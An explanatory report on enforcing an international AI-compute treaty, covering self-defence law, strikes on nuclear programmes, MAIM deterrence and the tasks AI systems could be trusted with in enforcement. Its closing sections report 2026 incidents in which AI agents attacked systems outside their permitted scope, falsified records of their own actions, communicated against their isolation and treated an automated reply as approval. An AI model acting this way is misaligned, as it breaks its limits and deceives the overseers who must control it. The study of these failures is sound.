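Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. Article 42 lets the Security Council authorise force, and Article 51 lets states defend themselves, alone or together, "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51. They argue that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, and that the danger could grow so quickly that self-defence might have to begin before anyone finished building it.

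A training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. A training run is computation on the state's own territory, with no direct effect abroad. Most lawyers would not call possessing nuclear weapons an armed attack either, although the weapons could kill millions of people.

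Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic definition of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A cluster that inspectors have been discussing for weeks does not meet that standard.

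The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, has a looser standard. Most of its experts thought a state could act at its last chance to defend itself, as long as the attacker had clearly committed to an armed attack. The last-chance condition suits Scher and colleagues' argument, because it may be too late to act once a dangerous model has copied itself. But a government that trains a model to design medicines has not committed to attacking anyone. If the model later harmed people against its makers' wishes, it is unclear whether the law would count this as an attack by the state.

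The case for self-defence would be much stronger if a government trained a model to disable another country's power grid and intelligence showed that the government planned to use it soon. The danger would then come from an intended attack, as in an ordinary war. But such cases are only a small part of what the draft treaty would forbid.

A panel convened by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan advised in 2004 that states should take dangers that are not yet imminent to the Security Council. The Council can act before any armed attack. Once it decides that a situation threatens the peace, it can impose sanctions and, if these are inadequate, authorise force. In 1992 its members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, so they could plausibly say the same about unmonitored AI training.

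A UN member that never signed the compute treaty has still accepted the Security Council's authority, because it promised on joining the UN to carry out the Council's decisions. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Even if the United States and China agreed to one, Russia, France or Britain could veto it. Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Council as a step before force but would let a treaty member attack without the Council's approval.

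The coalition could not give itself this power by treaty. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it, and obligations under the UN Charter take priority over other agreements. A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said he knew of no treaty that allowed force against an outsider except after an attack on a member. The promise not to retaliate would bind only the members. The target could call the airstrike an armed attack and claim the right to self-defence, and its allies could lawfully help it.

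The law on threats creates a further difficulty for Yudkowsky's plan. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, threatening it is unlawful too. The coalition might therefore breach the Charter just by announcing that it would bomb any unmonitored data centre. It would not breach the Charter by announcing that its members would ask the Council to authorise force, but this would deter fewer governments.

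The law on cyber sabotage is less settled. The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one, so malicious code that physically wrecked thousands of chips would probably qualify. Code that only corrupted a training run might not, but it could still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters it may decide for itself, such as economic policy. Governments disagree about whether a smaller intrusion is unlawful simply because it violates a country's sovereignty. Britain has said no such separate rule applies in cyberspace, while France and others think one does.

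States may answer a breach of their rights with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as they use no force. But a state that never signed the treaty has not breached it by training a model. The coalition would have to show that the state had violated another duty, such as the duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. Refusing to trade is legally much safer. In the Nicaragua case, the court did not consider an American trade embargo a breach of the rule against intervention, although a trade treaty may forbid such an embargo.

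### Force against nuclear programmes

Scher and colleagues cite several attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel said Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear weapons and called the attack self-defence. In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel.

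The bombs destroyed the reactor, but their effect on Iraq's programme is less clear. Yudkowsky has argued that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that Iraq had not yet organised a serious weapons programme. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started one in secret, using a different method, and it was close to success when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the strike, but the strike did not end its interest in the bomb.

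Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, infected Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas at high speed in thousands of centrifuges. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while operators in the control room saw normal readings. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a portable drive.

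Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. But its output of enriched uranium still rose in 2010, and researchers disagree about whether the Stuxnet worm delayed the programme by more than a few months. The worm also spread to around 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with Natanz. The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it amounted to an armed attack. It caused less damage than an airstrike and started no war, but it also gained little time.

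Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with bombs designed to reach deep underground. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the main sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Both estimates came from parts of the government that had just carried out the attack, and both were made without access to the tunnels.

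Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, so inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. The strikes had damaged the machines that enrich uranium, but not necessarily the stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale, in February 2026.

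Inspectors had lost access in a similar way in Iraq. After the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days in 1998, UN inspectors did not return for almost four years. An attack can therefore leave the attackers without information they need to decide whether to attack again.

North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept building more despite sanctions. MIRI cites those sanctions as an example of how to treat a state that defies worldwide rules, but Scher and colleagues concede that they did not stop North Korea. Other countries bombed Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but have not bombed North Korea since it acquired them. A government that expected the coalition to attack its data centres might conclude that it needed a bomb first.

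### How chips differ from centrifuges

Some of the lessons apply to chips, but force might work better against them because they are harder to replace. Iran could build new centrifuges in its own workshops, whereas very few countries can make an advanced AI chip. If the coalition controlled the supply, a state that lost 10,000 chips might never replace them. An airstrike would also release no radioactive material, although it could still kill people working in the building.

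The state's knowledge and will would survive an attack, as they did in Iraq. It would probably spread its next chips over several smaller clusters, below the size that satellites reliably detect. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs, so a programme rebuilt in hiding could be much harder to find than the one attacked.

Timing is the largest difference between enforcing limits on nuclear programmes and on AI. Nuclear programmes take years, and inspectors can measure the uranium. A cluster may finish a forbidden run in days, and the state can then copy the model onto a portable drive. Bombing the cluster after that would limit how many copies the state could run, but the state would still have the model. Iran's missing uranium poses a similar problem, but a country cannot duplicate uranium or send it over the internet.

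The target is also harder to identify. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it computes. An attack on a data centre shared by several customers could cut off services unrelated to AI.

### Ten thousand chips outside the agreement

Suppose the coalition finds the cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents in a state that never signed, and the government says it uses the machines for weather forecasting. The coalition could ask to inspect the site and offer free computing for the forecasts in return. It could also offer to buy the chips. They would cost about $300 million, far less than a war, but generous payments might encourage other governments to build clusters to sell.

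If the government refuses, the choice of measure depends heavily on the limit the coalition is trying to enforce. Under a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, the cluster would need more than six years at half speed to reach the limit, longer than the five-year working life assumed earlier for a chip. Denying replacement chips might therefore be enough to stop such a run, at least until better methods reduced the compute required. If methods improved threefold a year and the state waited two years before starting, it could match the abilities of a present-day 10²⁷ run in under nine months. Denial would give the coalition a few years to negotiate, impose sanctions or seek a Security Council resolution.

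Under a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, the cluster could finish a training run of that size in 2.3 days. Sanctions could not work in that time, and a legal case would barely have begun, so the coalition would have to attack almost at once or accept the breach. But force is also hardest to justify at this limit, because dozens of existing models took more compute to train. One more would add little danger unless the state had much better methods than everyone else, so an attack could hardly count as necessary for anyone's survival.

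| Measure | Effect on a cluster that already exists | Lawful without the Security Council? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips and cloud access | Cannot stop a short run, but hinders repair and growth | Generally yes |
| Sanctions | Make it more expensive to continue, usually over years | Often, unless a treaty forbids them |
| Cyber sabotage | Delays or ruins a run if saboteurs get in | Probably not |
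| Airstrike | Destroys the chips but not copies of the model | Almost certainly not |

Sabotage may be a poor compromise. The owner can disconnect the cluster from the internet, and the saboteurs would then probably need somebody inside. They might also fail without knowing it. If the government discovered them, it could expel foreign diplomats, move the chips and refuse any future inspection.

An airstrike would be technically easy if the state had weak air defences, since the target is a single small building. It would be far more dangerous if the state had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. The coalition would therefore be most tempted to attack the countries least able to resist, whether or not their clusters were the most dangerous. If the state had 10,000 chips and no nuclear weapons, the coalition could wait under the higher limit, because it would have several years to find out whether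 the machines were really forecasting the weather.

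## What if states disable each other's clusters without any agreement?

A government that feared a foreign cluster could hack or bomb it without a coalition, and a rival could do the same to that government's clusters. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that great powers were heading for this situation and that it could keep the peace. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

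They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might invent weapons fast enough to overwhelm every other state, including nuclear powers. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project whether they expected the state to keep control or lose it. A government that foresees this sabotage has less reason to start the project.

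### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of measures, which a worried state would climb only as far as it had to.

| Step | Example | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies read a laboratory's messages or recruit an employee | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | An insider corrupts the training data or the weights | A model that performs worse than expected |
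| Overt cyberattack | Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | The damage, and probably the culprit |
| Physical strike | Missiles hit the data centre | An attack on its territory |
| Wider hostilities | The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI | Open conflict |

They treat physical strikes as a last resort. Each step gives the target a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious.

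The three also list conditions that would make the standoff more stable. States should tell one another which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They should improve their cyber sabotage so that they rely less on missiles. They should build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that answer customers' questions. Inspections could later supplement spying.

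MAIM also works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so states should avoid protecting them too well, contrary to what supporters of hardening want. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* concludes that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of computer security. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, and criminals may be able to break into a laboratory that is left vulnerable to Chinese or American intelligence.

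The threat of sabotage can restrain a rival only if the rival's project is visible, the forbidden line is clear, the threat is credible, the sabotage would work and escalation stays limited. Failure of any one condition can break the scheme. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

### Seeing a building and seeing progress

Satellites can find the largest clusters, as earlier sections explained, and the most advanced projects need large clusters, so this part of Hendrycks and his co-authors' argument is well supported. But a state deciding whether to attack also needs to know what the chips are doing and how close the project is to superintelligence.

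In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold examines how hard it is to judge a rival's progress in AI. Chips and buildings are imperfect signs of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much as a larger cluster. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, although the United States had watched Chinese AI for years. Spies would have to follow many laboratories at many sites, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for them to report it. Governments would also try to mislead them, since a state that appears to be behind is less likely to be attacked.

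A missed breakthrough could leave a state at its rival's mercy, while a false alarm could start a war. False alarms may be far more common than missed breakthroughs because dangerous moments are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's work becomes dangerous in one month out of 100, and that intelligence officers notice 90% of the dangerous months but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the ordinary ones. In 1,000 months they would give nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so roughly 85% of the alarms would be wrong.

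Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied to Arnold and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They agreed that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but said this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They added that security at most AI laboratories is lax, so capable intelligence services can learn a great deal. That is true for now, but laboratories could tighten their security.

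Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who also helped write the draft treaty, calls this circular, because a state can credibly threaten a project only if it can tell when the project crosses the line, and it needs inspections to do that. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as an ordinary data centre, until the rival let inspectors in. Abecassis notes that this would be an unprecedented kind of blackmail, and that nobody could take the resulting information at face value.

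### Which project is too dangerous?

The clearest line Hendrycks proposes is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. He thinks this is the most likely route to a sudden, decisive lead. He expects it to take months or longer, which would leave time to respond.

Abecassis objects that this line is almost at the point of disaster. He also thinks a state could approach it in small steps. A laboratory might let AI write a little more of its code each month, and no single month would seem to justify an attack. The abilities involved are also hard to separate from useful ones, since a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research. Engineers can also extend a model's abilities after training, so inspecting the training run would not be enough to establish what the model can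 do.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test them. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. If states misunderstood each other at first, a government would learn from a minor act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

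The comparison with law is incomplete because in court a judge known to both sides decides what counts as reasonable, whereas under MAIM the accuser decides. The comparison with cyberattacks is also weak, because vague limits are tolerable when both sides can at least agree on what happened. Everyone can see when a power grid fails, but people outside a laboratory may not notice when its research stops depending on humans.

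Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the gathering of many chips in one place. Outsiders could check compliance with such a line far more easily. But it would forbid a great deal of harmless AI, and threatening to bomb a rival for building a large data centre would be much bolder.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

Under MAIM, a government threatens to attack first, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. He says that peace held because both sides knew a first strike would be futile, and that MAIM would instead make first strikes a regular instrument of policy.

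The attacker would also risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. A Chinese government that wanted to sabotage an American laboratory would have to accept some risk of nuclear retaliation, and a greater risk if it used missiles. It might decide that American dominance was the smaller danger, especially if it wasn't sure that superintelligence would bring dominance. Governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business and would see bombing a data centre as an outrage.

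Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change once governments understand what is at stake. They note that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as the act of aggression, and sabotaging it as self-defence. International law gives this view little support, as the previous section explained.

MAIM's defenders also say critics judge it by the wrong standard, since a saboteur doesn't need to retaliate or even be identified. A laboratory whose training runs kept failing would be discouraged whoever was responsible. This is a fair answer for covert sabotage, but not for missiles, whose origin is obvious, or for the threat itself, since a government can hardly issue a warning anonymously.

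### What sabotage can achieve

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies, so they can return to the last good version. Destroying the hardware would be harder still, because the chips differ in type, belong to different companies and are in different places. Operators who noticed an attack could cut the power before it spread. If a saboteur destroyed one chip in nine, about the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet broke at Natanz, a 90-day training run would take 101 days.

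In two war games about the race to superintelligence, Abecassis often saw the American and Chinese players sabotage each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but kept going. He says he has not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missiles halted development. War games show what players think is plausible and are weak evidence about real attacks, but nobody has better evidence.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in 2025 that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to move underground, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja seem right about the largest training runs. The number of targets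 matters more if the aim is to stop a whole country's progress.

The RAND researchers also asked why a threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that obeyed would lose its project, and a state that defied the threat would at worst lose it too. The difficulty becomes plain if one compares costs and gains. Let G be the value that a government places on winning the race, C the cost of trying, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. Trying is worthwhile on average if

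(1 − s) × G > C

A government that valued victory at 100 times the cost of the project would go ahead unless sabotage worked more than 99% of the time. If sabotage worked half the time, deterring the government would require another threat, such as a 10% chance of a war that it considered five times as bad as victory was good. Deterrence would then rest mainly on the risk of war. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, and thinks this reliance on war would make MAIM much more dangerous than its name implies. He adds that leaders often avoid gambles even when the average result looks favourable, which would make them easier to deter.

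Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM could be useful even against a state that insisted on racing. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research, and it might choose safer methods if threats concentrated on the riskiest ones. MAIM could therefore slow a race without preventing superintelligence, a weaker claim than the words "mutual assured" in its name suggest.

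A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* on Wildeford and Delaney's essay proposed theft as another form of sabotage, since stealing a rival's model weights would narrow the gap between the two states. Theft would reduce the danger that one state dominates, but it would increase the danger of losing control, because two governments would then be running the same system.

### Keeping the fight small

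A ladder of responses helps only if both sides can stop partway up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one way the lower steps might disappear. If laboratories became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten only missile strikes. Better computer security, though desirable for other reasons, would then make a crisis more dangerous.

Fear of being attacked first could also lead a state to escalate. If a government thinks its rival is about to strike, it may strike the rival's data centres and missile sites first, and the rival can work this out too. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. They also noted that a state that finished its superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack, which encourages every state to hurry.

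Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers exist because states are racing, and that agreed responses and constant communication would reduce them. Without such arrangements, they expect a country with a weak AI industry, like Russia, to consider outright war. They therefore want MAIM compared with an unmanaged race. This is reasonable if no treaty is available, but their best case relies on talks, inspections and shared definitions, which are most of what makes a treaty difficult.

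More participants would make the balance less stable. Suppose five states could each attack a foreign AI project, and each had an independent 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken attack would be almost 10% each year and 64% over ten years. The most nervous government would decide for all of them, as it would under an agreement that let any one signatory switch off everybody's chips.

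Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, protect and disperse their data centres, and strengthen society against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, so that no government faces a single moment when it must strike or submit. If he is right, states have little reason to attack preventively. If a recursion did produce a sudden lead, the promises would be hardest to keep just when states most needed them, and well-protected clusters would be harder for anyone to stop, including the members of a treaty.

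Oscar Delaney has estimated the probabilities at issue, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's judgements, but they show how a scheme can look plausible at each step and still be unlikely overall.

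### A ban that nobody voted for

MAIM most clearly fails the consent test, one of the four tests for pivotal acts, because the saboteur doesn't ask the owner or the host state. One party can also decide on it alone. The damage from a corrupted training run is easy to undo and a destroyed cluster takes longer to replace, but a war would be irreversible. No single attack is meant to settle the outcome, so none would be a pivotal act by itself.

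Repeated attacks could have a much larger effect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which threats of sabotage keep AI abilities low everywhere, and suggests this might happen by default. States might seldom have to attack, because governments would restrain their own companies to avoid provoking anyone. A company in Brazil might then be unable to find an investor for a large cluster, even though Brazil had threatened nobody and no parliament had passed a limit.

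Mutual sabotage would act as a worldwide ban on countries that could not protect their clusters. Unlike a law, it would have no published limit on FLOP, no exemption for medical research and no court to correct mistakes. A strong state could escape the ban by hiding its chips or threatening terrible retaliation, so the ban would constrain weak states more reliably than dangerous ones. Like Critch's pivotal process, it would involve many participants, but they would be working against one another and would not have agreed to the result.

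Like any delay, this would be worthwhile only if alignment researchers could use the time. If sabotage halved the pace of development, they would have eight years instead of four. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a successful standoff would also preserve the present balance of power, a drawback for those Americans who would rather use AI to make the world more democratic.

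### What a state knows before it acts

Under MAIM, a state relies on what its own spies and satellites can find. It can rarely show this evidence to allies or to the accused state without revealing how it got it. The accused state has no duty to explain anything. Its secrecy is weak evidence of guilt, because even if its project is harmless, the details that would prove its innocence would also help a saboteur.

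Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state would also receive declarations from the cluster's owner, which inspectors would check. A false declaration would itself be evidence, and nobody would have to guess how near a laboratory was to superintelligence. The treaty would make less difference to the United States and China, which would go on spying on each other, but each would still know far more than it would without inspectors.

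In an example from Arnold, American analysts notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Under a treaty, Washington could ask about the chips, and inspectors could examine the machines. Without one, the Chinese officials who could clear up the misunderstanding might not learn of it until the sabotage had begun.

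## What would AI systems be trusted to do in enforcement?

AI systems could do much of the work of enforcement faster than people, such as searching satellite images of whole countries, comparing training records with what the chips did, and studying the networks of data centres that a government might need to shut down. How far operators would have to trust these systems depends partly on how much damage could be done by a mistake or by a disloyal system, meaning one that secretly works against its operators because its training went wrong or somebody tampered with it. Operators need to trust the systems less if people can check the output before anyone acts on it.

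| Task | What an error could do | What a disloyal system could do | Can people check first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying satellite images | Miss a cluster, or send inspectors to a hospital | Leave out particular sites | Yes for the sites it lists, hardly for those it leaves out |
| Auditing declared training runs | Miss a breach, or accuse an honest developer | Approve a forbidden run, or leak trade secrets | Mostly, by repeating samples of the work |
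| Designing verification hardware | Put the same flaw into millions of chips | Plant a flaw that frees some chips from the rules | Yes, for months before production, but a subtle flaw may survive |
| Finding weaknesses in a target's systems | Give a false report, or crash the target while testing | Pass the weaknesses to somebody else, or attack early | Partly, on copies of the equipment |
| Disabling clusters without human approval | Wreck an innocent data centre, or start a war | Turn its access against its operators | No |

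### Work that people can check

A program that classifies satellite images only produces a list of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten see such images as a first filter and want other evidence to confirm what the images show. Inspectors can visit every building on the list, so a disloyal program could do more harm by leaving a building out than by wrongly including one.

Using several programs reduces this danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each program misses 10% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 ordinary buildings. One program alone would send inspectors to 1,000 innocent sites. If three programs made independent errors and inspectors visited only sites that at least two had flagged, they would visit about 30 innocent sites and miss 2.8% of the clusters. If one of the three were disloyal and never flagged a cluster, the other two would still find 81% of them. In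 practice, the errors would not be fully independent.

Auditing is harder because some of it requires judgement. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would have inspectors rerun declared work, and four include cryptographic proof of training. An AI could choose which parts to rerun, and the inspectors could then rely on the rerun's results instead of the AI's opinion. But rerunning a program doesn't show whether its code contains a forbidden research method. To find one, an AI would have to read the code and the records, and people could review only a small part of what it read.

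An investigation in August 2026 ran into this difficulty. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days on site to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". These agents found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The investigators then found several more that the reading agents had missed. The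 reading agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been running in the tests. An inspectorate that audited a developer with that developer's own model would have the same problem, and might prefer to use several models from different companies.

People would also have time to check verification hardware designed by an AI. Rival states could study the design for months, each with its own engineers and AI, before a factory made any chips. Any flaws they missed would be more serious than a bad satellite report, because every chip would have them. A developer can test whether a model does such work honestly. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated research jobs, varying how independently they worked and whether they faced replacement. None of the models could reliably tell the simulations from real use. But Souly names the choice of scenarios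 as a limitation, and a model that passed could still behave differently in a job the tests left out.

These tasks suit modestly aligned systems, meaning systems that usually do what their operators want but that nobody would trust with unsupervised power. Each task produces a list, an audit or a design, which affects no cluster until people act on it. Many such systems can work in parallel and check one another.

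### Finding weaknesses in a target's systems

To disable a cluster by cyberattack, a government would first need to find weaknesses in the cluster's defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested how well AI can do this using Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

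AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, which was smaller and simpler than most real ones. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

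If an AI system reports a weakness in a cluster's defences, people can check it on a copy of the same equipment, if they have one. Testing it on the cluster itself would be an intrusion and might alert the owner. The report is dangerous even before anybody uses it, because a thief or a disloyal AI system could pass it on. The cluster's owner could use the same report to repair the defences, so whether searching for weaknesses counts as hardening or as preparation for an attack depends on who receives the results.

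### Disabling clusters without human approval

The main reason to let an AI act alone is speed. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days, but officials could decide within hours whether to attack one cluster, so speed doesn't justify leaving them out of that decision. They couldn't practically approve each step of the attack, though. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the American firm Ballard Spahr, report in *AI Gone Rogue* that the agents in the Hugging Face breach took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, or at least one every ten seconds. People could choose the target and set limits, but they would have to trust the AI to stay within those limits while it made nearly all the decisions during the attack.

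An AI that disables clusters acts directly on the world, so nobody can review the result before it takes effect. It would also need access to foreign networks or to weapons, which it could use for other purposes. Additional AI systems offer less protection here than they do in checking satellite images. They could vote on whether to attack, but they couldn't undo the damage if the system with the access ignored the vote.

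Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists concerns AI that is too weak to carry one out. The AI safety researcher Seth Herd argues that sabotage by an AI capable enough to try, but far from all-powerful, could fail or provoke nuclear escalation. To use invented numbers, an AI that attacked 100 clusters with an independent 95% chance of disabling each would disable all of them only 0.6% of the time and would leave five running on average. The owners of those five would know they were under attack and would have good reason to hurry. If one owner was a nuclear state, its government might not believe that the attack would stop at data centres.

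Thomas Cederborg, who also writes about AI safety, has questioned how much even a complete success would achieve. He imagines a limited AI that permanently shuts down every competing project, with the approval of the UN Security Council. The winners have no rivals left, but pressure inside their own project still forces them to launch a final, far more powerful AI very soon, with little time to decide what goal to give it. They choose a way of combining everyone's wishes and miss a flaw in it. This second AI gives people long and happy lives while gently persuading them not to want to continue, and humanity dies out over a few dozen generations without anyone objecting.

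The story shows that the time an intervention gains depends on the people left in control as well as on the competitors they have stopped. It is deliberately extreme and doesn't show that such pressure is likely. Cederborg concludes that researchers should study the choice of goals now instead of relying on a pause to do it later. One reader objected that an act which doesn't gain ample time isn't pivotal. Another replied with Arbital's example of the fifty researchers running at high speed, whose success nobody could guarantee either.

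### How often agents went beyond their instructions in 2026

A human who approves only the target and the limits is relying on the AI to respect them. In its account of GPT-6 Astra's path to release, OpenAI says the model could cause severe harm in cyberspace either through malicious users or by acting without authorisation. Tests and incidents in 2026 give some idea of how often agents ignore their limits.

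In the July tests, OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards in an environment almost entirely cut off from the internet. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. They did so although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. A vote among those 533 would have approved the attack overwhelmingly, so agents built on the same few models are poor checks on one another.

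Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. An enforcement AI could face similar pressure if its operators told it to stop a training run that it couldn't reach by permitted means. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

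AISI had an incident of its own in the same month. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in all. The agents had live internet access, and AISI had disabled the filters that normally block hacking. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions and another laboratory's models took the rest.

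In September, AISI published results from simulations, involving no live systems, that measured how often a model attacked software outside the scope of a security test, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope software after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

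Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring an AI to ask first is therefore not enough. A person has to answer, and the AI must be unable to proceed without that person's approval, for example because someone else holds the passwords it needs.

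### From tests to enforcement

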